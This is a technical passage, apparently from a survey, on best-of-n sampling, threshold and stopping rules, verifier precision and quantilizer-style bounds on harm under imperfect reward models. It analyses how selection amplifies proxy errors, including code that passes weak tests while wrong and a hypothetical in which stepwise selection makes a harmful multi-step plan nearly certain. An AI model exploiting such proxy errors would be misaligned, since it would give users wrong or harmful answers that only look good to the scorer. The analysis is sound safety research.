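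Besides limiting the number of draws, a developer may want to limit the average density ratio, for example because the verifier is less reliable on answers the model rarely gives. As explained earlier, returning only answers that pass breaks any limit below 1/a. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate how much accuracy a developer loses by keeping to such a limit.

Without the limit, the gain in accuracy over a random answer is

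p × (1 − p) × (TPR − FPR) / a.

TPR − FPR, called Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that guesses. At the medium threshold the index is 0.48 and a is 0.164, so the gain is 61 percentage points, from 30% to 91%.

Suppose the average density ratio may be no more than 2, below the medium threshold's 6.1. Under this limit, the sequential method described earlier accepts about one in six failing answers. Accuracy drops to 57%, and the average number of draws falls from 6.1 to 3.3. In the batched version of best-of-n that Mukherjee and colleagues study, the program draws all its answers at once and returns a random passing answer, or a random answer if none passes. A batch of four stays within the limit and is correct 56% of the time, but a batch of five exceeds it. Sequential sampling is therefore slightly more accurate here and uses fewer draws on average, but a batch is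 easier to run in parallel.

(The paper's theorem on the largest permissible batch for a perfect verifier contains a slip. It allows any batch size once the limit reaches (1 − p)/p, but the correct figure is 1/p, the density ratio of a rule that returns only correct answers.)

Relaxing the limit never lowers accuracy when the verifier is better than guessing, but it can widen the gap between the imperfect verifier and a perfect one under the same limit. At a limit of 2, a perfect verifier would achieve 76%, and the medium threshold falls 19 points short. At 3.3, the perfect verifier reaches 100% and the shortfall is 28 points. Beyond that, only the imperfect verifier can improve, so the shortfall shrinks to 9 points at a limit of 6.1 and then stays constant. Mukherjee and colleagues call these three stages the transport, policy improvement and saturation regimes. In their experiments with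 Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-14B, averaged over 5,000 runs, the measured curves followed this pattern.

The sequential method requires a value for *a*, because *a* determines how many failing answers to let through. A program can estimate *a* from scores alone, but it can't estimate the precision of the passes that way.

### Programs that pass their tests and are still wrong

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the precision ceiling for code. The verifiers were the unit tests that come with two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ were then used to check which passing programs were correct. One task was to write a program that returns the positive numbers in a list. A program that also rounded every number down to an integer passed the original tests, which contained only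 integers, but failed the extended ones.

Weaker models had lower accuracy ceilings under resampling. Among programs that passed the original tests, a larger share were wrong when the model solved fewer tasks at the first attempt. For many of these models, the ceiling was below the accuracy of a single answer from GPT-4o, so they could not match it however many times they resampled. The pattern came largely from tasks with poor unit tests.

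Part of this follows from the formula for precision. If a verifier passes every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, its precision is 98% for a model with p = 0.8, 81% at p = 0.3 and 34% at p = 0.05. A weaker model submits more wrong answers for every correct one, so a larger share of its passes are mistakes, even if the verifier has the same error rates for both models.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts to allow before returning no answer. They counted a correct answer as a benefit of 1, a wrong one that passed as a loss, and no answer as 0, with no penalty for computing. When the loss was four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, and when the loss was large enough, it was best to make no attempts.

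Precision doesn't depend on the number of draws for a single task, but a low limit can still make sense because the experiment covers many tasks of different difficulty. Easy tasks usually produce a pass within a few attempts, so most of the tasks that remain are hard ones, where passes are less reliable.

Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In it, 58% of tasks are easy (p = 0.87) and the rest are hard (p = 0.13). The verifier passes all correct programs and 25% of wrong ones. The figures below are calculated from these values.

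| Attempt that first passes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is correct | 84% | 58% | 42% | 38% |

If a wrong answer does r times as much harm as a correct one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only while this chance is above r/(1 + r). For r = 1 the cutoff is 50%, so the program should make two attempts. For r = 4 the cutoff is 80%, so the program should make only one. For r = 10 the cutoff is 91%, and even the first attempt isn't worthwhile.

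A limit on draws can therefore improve the answers users receive, which it could not do in the earlier abstention example with a single prompt. With one draw, this model answers 67% of tasks and gets 84% of those right. With unlimited draws, it answers every task but gets only 72% right.

In the experiments, precision fell steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. They used human-written tests with no false negatives. A working system would often have to use tests written by a language model, and those could behave differently.

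Later work on mathematics is consistent with this. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found that the more attempts a model needed before an answer passed, the more likely that answer was to be a false positive. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that the gap between automatic and manual marking persisted as the number of samples changed, and that false positives were more common on harder problems.

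## How is a threshold set when score distributions are unknown and differ between prompts?

A program can set a separate threshold for each prompt, using the scores it has seen so far. This avoids the very uneven selection pressure that a single score threshold applies across prompts. Published methods that do this need fewer draws than best-of-n for a similar result, but fewer draws do not always mean less selection pressure. Measured by KL divergence, a fixed threshold applies less pressure than best-of-n only if it saves more than about 63% of the draws.

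### One threshold on two prompts

Suppose proxy scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 on two prompts, but average 1 on the first and −1 on the second. With a threshold of τ = 2, about 16% of draws on the first prompt meet it, so sampling takes 6.3 draws on average and the KL divergence is 1.84 nats. On the second prompt only 0.135% do, so sampling takes 741 draws on average and the KL divergence is 6.6 nats.

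The second prompt's lower scores may mean nothing. Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, which puts the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

e^(R_A) / [e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)].

This depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 2 to every score on one prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. The two prompts could be equally easy, in which case the extra 735 draws come from an arbitrary offset. Such offsets may be common. Kalayci and colleagues scored 960 answers to each of 100 prompts and found that the median score varied widely between prompts.

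Alternatively, the second prompt may really be harder. The rule then draws the most samples where good answers are rarest, which is also where acceptance depends most on the proxy's errors. Suppose each prompt's average score is accurate, but half the variance of scores around that average comes from independent, normally distributed error. Accepted answers on the two prompts have similar average scores, 2.5 and 2.3, but their average true rewards are 1.8 and 0.6.

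Limiting the number of draws reduces the imbalance. With at most 64 draws, the program takes 61 on average on the second prompt, so the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 61 ≈ 4.1 nats. In 92% of runs no answer reaches the threshold. If the program then returns the best answer drawn, the KL divergence is about 3.2 nats, almost the same as for best-of-64. If it abstains instead, the answers it returns in the other runs are still 6.6 nats from the base policy.

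### Percentile and cost-based thresholds

A percentile threshold accepts a fixed share of answers to each prompt, such as the top 5%. A cost-based threshold is set by solving the reservation equation for each prompt with the same sample cost, c. The table compares both with the fixed score and adds a third prompt with more widely spread scores. It assumes that each prompt's score distribution is known.

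| Proxy scores | Fixed score, τ = 2 | Top 5% | Cost-based, c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, s.d. 1 | 6.3 draws (1.8 nats) | 20 draws (3.0 nats) | 38 draws (3.6 nats) |
| Mean −1, s.d. 1 | 741 draws (6.6 nats) | 20 draws (3.0 nats) | 38 draws (3.6 nats) |
| Mean −1, s.d. 2 | 15 draws (2.7 nats) | 20 draws (3.0 nats) | 70 draws (4.3 nats) |

The percentile threshold applies the same optimisation pressure to every prompt, and it takes fewer draws than a fixed score to reach the same average KL divergence. On the first two prompts, an average of 4.2 nats takes 374 draws on average with the fixed score and 68 with a percentile threshold.

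A percentile threshold sets no minimum quality. If every answer to a prompt is bad, it still accepts the best 5%. Jacobson and colleagues therefore distinguish reward models whose scores are comparable across prompts, such as those that estimate the chance that an answer is correct. Converting these scores to percentiles optimises each answer's rank among answers to the same prompt rather than average accuracy.

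With the cost-based threshold, a prompt's average score doesn't affect how long sampling continues, but a wider spread of scores leads to more sampling, even when the extra spread is error in the reward model, as in the earlier examples.

Jacobson and colleagues combine the two approaches by converting scores to percentiles and subtracting the same penalty for each draw on every prompt. Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the prompt, so a program that draws answers one at a time can use the same percentile threshold for all of them. If it takes N draws on average, the answers it accepts have a mean percentile of 1 − 1/(2N). Best-of-n has a mean percentile of n/(n + 1), so the threshold can match it with an average of (n + 1)/2 draws, about half as many.

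A threshold with the same mean percentile as best-of-40 needs about half as many draws, 20.5 on average, but it reduces optimisation pressure by only one of two measures. The maximum density ratio falls from 40 to 20.5, while the KL divergence rises from 2.71 to 3.02 nats. Lowering the KL divergence as well would require a threshold that needs fewer than about n/e draws on average (15 in this case), which would lower the mean percentile.

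### Learning the threshold while sampling

The score distribution is unknown when sampling starts. Drawing 1,000 answers to find the cutoff for the top 5% uses far more than the 20 draws the search needed. Kalayci and colleagues' algorithm instead learns the threshold during the search.

After each draw, the algorithm calculates an upper confidence bound on the optimal threshold, a value that the true threshold is unlikely to exceed. It stops once the best score so far reaches that bound. It uses an upper bound instead of a best guess because a threshold that is too low ends the search before later draws can correct it, while one that is too high leads to more draws, which improve the estimate.

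Because the program checks the bound after every draw, the bound has to be valid at all of those checks together, with probability at least 1 − δ. For exponential scores, Kalayci and colleagues prove that this holds for

upper bound on τ = m × ln(m/c), with m = (sample mean) × (1 + r),

where r is a safety margin that shrinks as the number of draws, n, grows:

r = the smaller of 1/2 and √[(6/n) × ln(2n(n + 1)/δ)].

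The main theorem compares this rule with one that knows the distribution from the start. When the bound is valid, the two rules behave differently only if the best score lies between the true threshold and the upper bound. The learning rule then keeps sampling when it should have stopped. For exponential scores, the total expected loss from these extra draws is at most about the mean score, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The result requires the mean to be at least e (about 2.7) times the sample cost. It also requires the type of distribution to be known in advance, since no rule can guarantee a small loss on every distribution.

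The constants matter at realistic sample sizes. With δ = 0.05, the margin r stays at its maximum of 1/2 for the first 372 draws. For exponential scores with mean 1 and c = 0.01, a program that knew the distribution would take 100 draws on average. Even if the sample mean is exactly right, the learning rule takes roughly 700, so sampling reduces the net reward by 7 points instead of 1. Guarding against stopping too early therefore permits more selection pressure and raises the ceiling on KL divergence, the logarithm of the expected number of draws, from 4.6 to about 6.6 nats.

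### From raw scores to a common scale

For real reward models, Kalayci and colleagues adapt the algorithm so that one cost makes sense for every prompt. They choose a benchmark score, κ, at the 99th percentile of the prompt's scores, and convert each score R into an "acceptance rate":

acceptance rate = the smaller of 1 and 2e^R / (e^R + e^κ).

An answer's acceptance rate is twice the Bradley–Terry probability that a user prefers it to an answer with the benchmark score, κ. The rate is 1 at the benchmark, 0.54 one point below it, and 0.24 two points below it. The reservation equation uses this rate as the reward.

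Once the program has a minimum number of answers, it repeats these steps after each draw:

1. Take e^R for every score and keep the values above the median.
2. Fit an exponential distribution to the distances between those values and the median, and calculate lower and upper confidence bounds on its scale.
3. Use the lower bound to estimate the benchmark κ.
4. Use the upper bound to model the upper tail, convert the modelled scores to acceptance rates and solve the reservation equation.
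5. Stop if the acceptance rate of the best answer so far reaches the resulting threshold.

In the variant with a target quality, a target acceptance rate such as 0.9 replaces the threshold in the last step.

### How far the benchmark limits the pressure

The search stops at the first answer that scores at or above the benchmark. If the benchmark is at the true 99th percentile, the program draws at most 100 answers on average, so the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

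Within that limit, the cost has little influence on the number of draws. For normal scores with standard deviation 1, as on the first two prompts, solving the reservation equation on the acceptance-rate scale gives about 50 draws at c = 0.002 and 90 at c = 0.0002. On the raw scale, a tenfold cut in cost raised the expected number of draws about eightfold. The optimisation pressure therefore depends mainly on the choice of the 99th percentile. Kalayci and colleagues chose it to compete with best-of-n at around n = 100, not because the proxy is reliable up to that point.

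The accuracy of the limit depends on the estimate of κ. If 0.5% of answers exceed the estimated benchmark, the limit doubles to 200 draws (5.3 nats), and if 0.1% do, it rises to 1,000 draws (6.9 nats). Some of this error would remain even with unlimited data, because the values of e^R may not follow an exponential distribution. The table shows where the fitted 99th percentile falls when scores are normally distributed, leaving out the confidence bounds.

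| Standard deviation of scores | Share of answers above the fitted benchmark | Limit on average draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20% | about 490 |
| 0.5 | 0.97% | about 100 |
| 1 | 1.9% | about 50 |
| 2 | 2.3% | about 40 |

With a much wider spread, the program stops after about ten draws at most, unless its minimum sample size is larger. Exponentiating makes the top score so large that it accounts for nearly all of the average in step 2. After k draws, the fitted benchmark is then roughly 8/k times the top score's e^R, so it falls below that e^R once k passes 8.

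(The pseudocode as printed adds a further complication. It takes the 99th percentile of the fitted curve, but that curve describes only the top half of the scores. This makes the benchmark the 99.5th percentile overall, which would double the limit to 200 draws if the fit were accurate.)

Jacobson and colleagues noticed the same sensitivity to scale and point out that reward models differ in scale by orders of magnitude. They rescale the scores before using a similar fit. The fit still overestimates the percentile of the best answer so far, and a program that used the uncorrected fit would stop too early, so they correct it with a model trained on scores from other prompts.

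Having to estimate percentiles removes much of the saving from this method, which draws at most two batches and chooses the size of the second after seeing the first. With known percentiles and no penalty for waiting time, it matches the mean percentile of best-of-40 with 25.0% fewer draws. With estimated percentiles the saving is 10.1%, compared with 48.75% for an ideal rule that draws one answer at a time. These are averages over 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set.

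The expected number of draws caps the optimisation pressure no matter how badly a program estimates its threshold. A developer can therefore bound that pressure by counting draws, or by imposing a hard limit on them, without relying on the fitted distribution.

### Kalayci and colleagues' experiments

The team used 100 prompts from each of the AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF datasets, with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. They call each of the 1,600 combinations of prompt, language model and reward model a generation profile. For each profile they generated and scored 960 answers, then shuffled the order 100 times to simulate repeated searches.

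The first experiment compared the adaptive rule with fixed values of n on net reward (acceptance rate minus sampling cost), at four sampling costs between 0.0002 and 0.002. The adaptive rule matched or beat the best fixed n in nearly all cases, and it doesn't require finding that n first.

In the second, best-of-n took as many draws on each prompt as the adaptive rule had taken on average for that prompt. Counting ties as half, the adaptive rule returned the higher-scoring answer in more than 54% of comparisons at most of the cost settings. Its win rate was close to 50% when both methods took few draws and rose above 54% when the budget exceeded 100 draws.

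A threshold rule would do better if the score distribution were known. The threshold could then be fixed at the percentile that gives an average of n draws. When this rule and best-of-n are applied to the same sequence of answers and n is large, none of the first n answers reaches the threshold in 37% of runs, so the threshold rule continues and ends up with a higher score. In another 48%, both methods return the same answer. Counting ties as half, the threshold rule's win rate is 61%, so having to learn the distribution appears to remove more than half of the possible advantage.

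The third experiment compared the adaptive rule, at different target acceptance rates, with the fixed n that gave the same average acceptance rate. For targets of 0.75 and above, the adaptive rule took 15–35% fewer samples. The reduction became smaller again as the target approached 1, because searches began to reach the limit of 960 answers.

Kalayci and colleagues measure success in all of these experiments, including the breakdowns by model and dataset in the appendices, with the same reward model that selected the answers. They report no separate measure of true reward. A win in the second experiment means that the adaptive rule found a higher proxy reward with the same number of draws. Stronger selection pressure would produce that result whether or not the answers were better.

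The third experiment used 15–35% fewer draws, which also lowered the ceiling on the density ratio, but this is far short of a 63% saving. A fixed threshold with the same 15–35% saving would have a KL divergence about 0.6 to 0.8 nats higher than the best-of-n run it replaced.

### BEACON's Bayesian stopping rule

*BEACON* treats the scores on each prompt as normally distributed with an unknown mean and variance, and updates its estimates of both after each answer. It starts with no information about either, so it needs three answers before it can decide whether to stop.

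From then on, the program keeps track of the best score so far, z, the estimated mean, μ, and the estimated spread, σ. It calculates how far the best score stands above the average,

(z − μ) / σ,

and looks up an index for that value in a table. The index is the highest cost per draw, in units of σ, at which it would still be worth continuing. The program stops when the index is at or below c/σ. The table takes account of how many draws remain and of what the next scores might reveal about the distribution. It does not depend on the prompt, so a developer can calculate it once and reuse it.

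The rule takes more draws when scores vary more. With a known distribution and unlimited draws, the default cost of c = 0.1 would lead to an average of 3.2 draws for a standard deviation of 0.5 and 9.6 for a standard deviation of 2. Like other cost-based thresholds, the rule treats variation from error the same as variation from quality.

When scores are uniformly low, BEACON stops early, whereas a fixed score threshold keeps the program sampling. In one illustration, BEACON stops after three failed attempts at a simple proof of Fermat's Last Theorem score −2.0, −2.2 and −1.8. With a fixed threshold of 2, the program would keep searching for the rare failed proof that the reward model wrongly scores as a good one. BEACON still returns a failed proof, but choosing from only three samples applies little selection pressure.

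BEACON also protects its estimates against outliers, but only low ones. When updating its estimates, it replaces any score below the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution with the current mean. It leaves unusually high scores alone because the goal is to find the maximum. A score inflated by error therefore enters the estimates unchanged, and because it is far above the average, its answer is likely to end the search and be returned.

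BEACON's tests, unlike those of Kalayci and colleagues, include a measure of true reward. On 120 competition mathematics problems, the program selected answers with one of two reward models and then checked whether they were correct. The table gives the results with the larger reward model and a limit of 32 draws. The last column is the logarithm of the average number of draws, which is an upper bound on the average KL divergence. For best-of-32, the KL divergence is 2.50 nats.

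| Model | Accuracy, best-of-32 | Accuracy, BEACON | Average draws, BEACON | Ceiling on KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 | 2.76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 | 1.87 |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 | 1.61 |

For Qwen and Grok, BEACON used so few draws that its average KL divergence must have been lower than that of best-of-32. For Llama, it halved the draws, which lowers the upper bound on the density ratio but does not determine which method had the higher KL divergence.

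The lower pressure did not improve the answers. Across both reward models, the mathematics problems and a set of 805 general instructions, BEACON scored slightly below best-of-32 in 11 of 12 comparisons. Each difference is small. For Llama's accuracy, the gap between the two methods was smaller than the standard errors of 1.3 and 1.6 percentage points. In a separate test, lowering the cost from 0.5 to 0.01 raised the average number of draws from 4.1 to 28.4 and accuracy from 47.8% to 54.2%. Over-optimisation apparently did not set in within 32 draws, so these tests cannot show whether BEACON would prevent it.

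BEACON's optimality guarantee assumes an accurate reward model. The paper lists systematic errors in the scores as a limitation, and suggests using several reward models and considering their disagreement when deciding whether to stop.

### Sharing a budget between prompts

*AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) adapts the number of draws without using a stopping threshold. It starts with a fixed total budget for a batch of prompts, spends a small part on every prompt to estimate the score distributions, then divides the rest according to where further draws should raise the top score most. With only one prompt in the batch, as Jacobson and colleagues point out, the whole budget goes to that prompt, so the method becomes best-of-n with twice the waiting time.

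This method keeps the total number of draws fixed, so it saves none and only shifts selection pressure between prompts. For example, suppose two prompts have normally distributed scores, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and share 32 draws. An equal split gives each prompt best-of-16, with a KL divergence of 1.84 nats. Giving 11 draws to the first prompt and 21 to the second maximises the expected total score. This lowers the average KL divergence slightly, to 1.79 nats, but raises it to 2.09 on the second prompt. If the second prompt's scores are more spread out only because the reward model is noisier there, the method has moved draws from the prompt with more reliable scores to the one with less reliable scores.

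## What can a threshold guarantee when the proxy's error is unknown?

If nothing is known about the proxy's error, a threshold can limit the harm from selection but cannot guarantee that selection improves the answers. If the threshold accepts a fraction a of the base policy's answers, the average harm of the accepted answers is at most 1/a times the base policy's average. Tighter guarantees exist, but each needs an assumption about the error that the scores alone cannot confirm.

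### Two worlds with the same scores

Suppose an answer's proxy score is its percentile, u, between 0 and 1. Its true score, U, equals u if the proxy is perfect and 1 − u if the proxy ranks every answer backwards.

The scores have the same distribution in both worlds, so a rule that uses only scores behaves the same way in both. If the answers it returns have a mean percentile of m, their average true reward is m in the first world and 1 − m in the second. A random answer averages 0.5 in either world, so a rule that does better than this in one world does worse by the same amount in the other. No rule based only on scores can therefore guarantee an average true reward above 0.5.

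A trained reward model is unlikely to rank every answer backwards, but smaller failures cause the same problem. In the last column below, the proxy ranks answers perfectly except that the 1% it scores highest are worthless.

| Rule | U = u | U = 1 − u | U = u, but 0 in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answer | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.490 |
| Threshold at the top sixteenth | 0.969 | 0.031 | 0.810 |
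| Best-of-16 | 0.941 | 0.059 | 0.793 |
| Threshold at the top 1% | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.359 |

A second scorer doesn't remove the difficulty, because the combined score could still rank answers either correctly or backwards, however the program combines the two scores.

### How much harm can selection add?

Let H be the harm an answer does, which is zero or more, and let h be the average harm under the base policy. Since the threshold rule makes each acceptable answer 1/a times as likely, the average harm of the answers it returns is 1/a times the part of h that comes from acceptable answers. That part cannot exceed h, so

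average harm after selection ≤ h / a.

This formula does not depend on the proxy's accuracy. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, the limit is 0.16% at a = 1/16, 10% at a = 1/1,000, and 100% at a = 1/10,000, where the threshold guarantees nothing. MIRI describes the same result for Taylor's quantilizers: choosing at random from the top 10% of actions causes, on average, at most 10 times as much harm as following the base distribution.

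The bound is exact when every harmful answer passes the threshold. The earlier cap on density ratios gives best-of-n the same worst case, with n in place of 1/a, but best-of-n comes close to it only when the harmful answers outscore almost everything else. The table shows how often each rule returns a harmful answer when h is 1 in 10,000.

| Where the harmful answers score | Threshold, a = 1/16 | Best-of-16 | Threshold, same KL as best-of-16 (a = 0.160) |
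|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all scores | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Just inside the top sixteenth | 0.16% | 0.061% | 0.063% |
| At the very top | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.063% |

Carey proves that no rule can have a better worst case than a quantilizer without giving up some proxy reward. Under any rule, all the harm might come from the answer whose probability the rule raises most, so the worst case is always h times the maximum density ratio. As explained earlier, a quantilizer gets the most proxy reward for a given maximum density ratio.

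### From a limit on harm to a guaranteed true reward

The same reasoning gives a guarantee for true reward if someone knows how much the proxy overrates the base policy's answers on average. Call this amount k, counting an underrated answer as zero. Overrating is then a kind of harm, and selection multiplies it by at most 1/a:

true reward ≥ average accepted proxy reward − k / a.

The right-hand side has the same form as the net return from a search in which each draw costs k. The threshold with the best guarantee therefore solves the reservation equation with k as the cost,

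E[(R − τ)+] = k,

and the true reward it guarantees is τ. If sampling also has a cost, c, the equation uses c + k, and τ is the guaranteed reward after costs.

For exponential scores with mean 1, an average overrating k of 0.01 gives the same threshold, 4.61, as the earlier sampling cost of 0.01. The threshold falls to 2.30 when k is 0.1, which accepts 10% of samples, and to 0.69 when k is 0.5, which accepts half.

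This protection gives up a lot of true reward when the error is harmless. In the earlier example with standard normal true rewards and independent standard normal errors, k is 0.40. The threshold with the best guarantee is 0.37, which is reached after only 2.5 draws on average. It guarantees a true reward of 0.37 and achieves 0.69. Someone who knew that the errors were independent and normal would make 28 draws at c = 0.01 and get a true reward of 1.56.

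Carey's version of the guarantee uses the net average error, in which underrated answers can cancel out overrated ones. It therefore requires a limit on how far the proxy can underrate an answer. Without that limit, only the base policy has any guarantee, because large underratings among rejected answers could cancel out equally large overratings among accepted ones.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. In a walking task, the proxy rewarded leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise it fell over. Quantilizers, which imitated only the demonstrations with the highest proxy reward, beat the maximising agents on all three tasks. But only the quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of walking demonstrations did much better than an agent that imitated every demonstration. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did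 somewhat worse than plain imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied. Carey notes that the agents learned from a limited set of demonstrations and only approximated a true quantilizer, so their results could fall short of the theory.

### Why the limit must hold for each prompt

The rate of harmful answers can rise sharply even when the average number of draws across prompts is low. The earlier program makes one draw on each of 99 prompts and an average of 901 on the hundredth, so it averages 10 draws per prompt. If 1% of the base policy's answers to the hundredth prompt are harmful and none of its answers to the others are, its overall rate of harmful answers is 1 in 10,000. If the harmful answers also have the highest scores, the program returns one every time it answers the hundredth prompt, and the overall rate rises a hundredfold to 1 in 100.

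An accurately estimated percentile threshold avoids this. A hard limit of m draws per prompt also avoids it, by keeping the chance of returning a harmful answer to that prompt at or below m × h.

### When harm is already common

The bound is useful only for rare harm. If 5% of the base policy's answers are harmful, a threshold with a = 1/16 could return harmful answers 80% of the time, and one with a = 1/20 could return only harmful answers. For ordinary mistakes, the bound often guarantees nothing. A model that gets 70% of its answers to a mathematics problem wrong could get 100% wrong after selection with any a below 0.7. Only information about the verifier's accuracy on that problem can rule this out.

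*When to use quantilization* defends the assumption that harm is rare when the demonstrators are human. People may forget to mention some failures when they write a reward function, but they are unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make. This argument is less reassuring for a language model, which may often make mistakes that its reward model also fails to penalise.

### Chains of selected steps

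The limit can also fail when a program selects each step of a task separately. Suppose an agent takes ten actions, and at each step the program samples until an action scores in the top quarter. This makes each acceptable action 4 times as likely, so a sequence of ten such actions becomes 4^10, or about a million, times as likely.

For example, a harmful plan might need ten particular actions, each of which the base policy takes a quarter of the time. The base policy would complete the plan about once in a million runs. If those actions score highest at every step, the selecting program completes the plan every time, with only 40 draws per run on average.

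With those 40 draws, the program could instead generate four complete ten-step plans and choose one, which limits the density ratio to 4. To keep the overall ratio below 16 while selecting at every step, it must accept at least 76% of actions at each step. The danger comes from harms that depend on a combination of steps. If each step does separate harm and doesn't affect later steps, selecting the top quarter at each step multiplies the total harm by at most 4.

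### Draws that depend on earlier answers

Some methods deliberately let high-reward answers influence later draws. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, Yu, Di and colleagues (2025) start with an ordinary prompt. When an answer's reward reaches a cutoff, they add it to the model's context, so the model sees it when writing the next answer. After n draws, they return the answer with the highest reward.

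Yu and colleagues treat the language model as a mixture of answering styles. Seeing earlier answers shifts the mixture towards the styles most likely to have produced them. They prove that sequential sampling can need fewer draws than independent sampling to find a near-optimal answer, and their method did consistently better than common alternatives in experiments. But their theory measures success with the same reward used to filter answers, so it doesn't account for proxy error.

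To see what could happen with an imperfect proxy, suppose the model has two styles.

- **The plain style** accounts for 99.9% of first draws. One in ten of its answers passes the cutoff, and none is harmful.
- **The showy style** accounts for the other 0.1%. All its answers pass. Nine in ten are good answers just like the plain style's passing ones, and the tenth is harmful and gets the top score.

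The base rate of harm is 1 in 10,000, so independent best-of-32 returns a harmful answer at most 0.32% of the time. With filtering, only good answers are added to the context, and each is nine times as likely under the showy style as under the plain style. The filter leaves out failing answers, which would have made the plain style more likely. After three good answers the model uses the showy style for 42% of its draws, and after five for 98%. Over 32 draws, the filtered program returns a harmful answer in about 49% of runs.

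A weaker limit still holds under this model of mixed styles. Each draw's chance of being harmful is at most the rate of harmful answers in the worst style, so the chance of returning a harmful answer is at most n times that rate. Here the limit is 32 × 10% = 320%, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 100% anyway.

### What if the average squared error is known?

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* starts from a different assumption. It supposes that the proxy has a known mean squared error on the base policy's answers to the prompt:

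ε² = E[(R − U)²].

Selection can still concentrate the largest errors, but only to a limited extent. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error among returned answers is at most ε times the square root of the average density ratio. For a threshold this is

average error ≤ ε / √a.

The bound is exact if all the error falls on accepted answers and is the same size for each. With ε = 0.1 and a = 1/16, accepted answers could be overrated by 0.4 on average. An ε of 0.1 is also just large enough for the top 1% of answers to be worthless, as in one of the worlds in the first table.

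The bound k/a is tighter when the proxy's errors are rare and severe, and ε/√a is tighter when they are small and widespread. At a = 1/16, if the proxy overrates one answer in 10,000 by 1 and scores the rest perfectly, k/a limits the average overrating to 0.0016, while ε/√a limits it to 0.04. If the proxy instead overrates every answer by 0.01, the limits are 0.16 and 0.04.

The squared-error bound also explains why best-of-n can degrade. The average density ratio of best-of-n is about n/2 for large n, so the bound on its error grows with √n. The paper proves that the loss can grow this fast. For any large n, there is a base policy, a proxy and a true reward for which best-of-n falls short of a good policy by roughly ε√n.

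A small n limits the error but may miss the good answers. How many draws it takes to find them depends on coverage, C, which is the average density ratio of the good policy one would like to match. If 5% of the base policy's answers are correct and the good policy returns a random correct one, C is 20. The paper shows that no algorithm, however many draws it makes, can guarantee a shortfall smaller than

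¼ × ε√C

for C of at least 16. Best-of-n can fail to come near this limit even with the ideal n, because its guaranteed shortfall shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3). Cutting ε to an eighth then cuts the guarantee to a quarter, ignoring logarithmic factors.

A threshold has a similar weakness, as a short derivation shows for true rewards between 0 and 1. At most a share C × a of the good policy's answers have a density ratio above 1/a, so capping its ratios at 1/a costs at most C × a. The threshold gets at least as much proxy reward as this capped policy, and the proxy can be wrong by ε/√a about each of them. The shortfall is therefore at most

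C × a + 2ε/√a.

With the best choice of a, this is 3 × (Cε²)^(1/3), which depends on ε in the same way as best-of-n does. For example, with C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the best threshold accepts 0.7% of answers and guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.35.

The guarantee is much better when the good policy's density ratio never exceeds 16, because the first term then disappears at a = 1/16 and the shortfall is at most 0.08. This applies to tasks with right and wrong answers, where a policy that returns a random correct answer raises every correct answer's probability by the same factor. On such tasks, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is also close to optimal.

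### Inference-time pessimism

To do better when the good policy's density ratios are uneven, the paper proposes an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims for the distribution that maximises proxy reward minus a penalty on the average density ratio. The strength of the penalty is β, and the resulting density ratio is

(R − λ)+ / β,

where λ is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This requires

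E[(R − λ)+] = β,

which is the reservation equation again, with β as the cost of a draw. The algorithm therefore has a cost-based threshold built in, and it never returns an answer that scores below λ except as a fallback. Unlike an ordinary stopping rule, it accepts answers above the threshold with a probability that rises with their score.

In practice it works like this:

1. Draw N answers and use their scores to estimate λ.
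2. Go through N answers in turn, accepting each with probability (R − λ)+ / (R_max − λ), where R_max is the highest possible score.
3. Return the first accepted answer, or one extra unscreened draw if there is none.

The paper's theory uses fresh answers in the second step, but its experiments reuse the first batch.

For the exact distribution, the shortfall is at most

ε√C + βC/2 + ε²/(2β).

The paper gives this bound without the constants. Setting β = ε/√C reduces the bound to 2ε√C. In the example with C = 16 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.08, compared with 0.35 for the best threshold. The guarantee holds without a cap on the good policy's individual density ratios.

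The guarantee also does not weaken as N grows, because N only determines how closely the algorithm approximates its target, while β sets the selection pressure. The same is true of a percentile threshold, because raising the limit on draws never takes the density ratio above 1/a.

The table compares the rules when scores are percentiles and each rule returns responses with a mean percentile of 0.941. It leaves out the draws needed to estimate λ or the threshold. For all three rules, the maximum density ratio equals the average number of draws.

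| Rule | Average draws | Average density ratio | Largest average error, ε = 0.1 | Largest share of harmful answers, h = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 8.3 | 0.29 | 0.16% |
| Threshold, a = 0.118 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0.29 | 0.085% |
| Inference-time pessimism | 11.3 | 7.6 | 0.27 | 0.11% |

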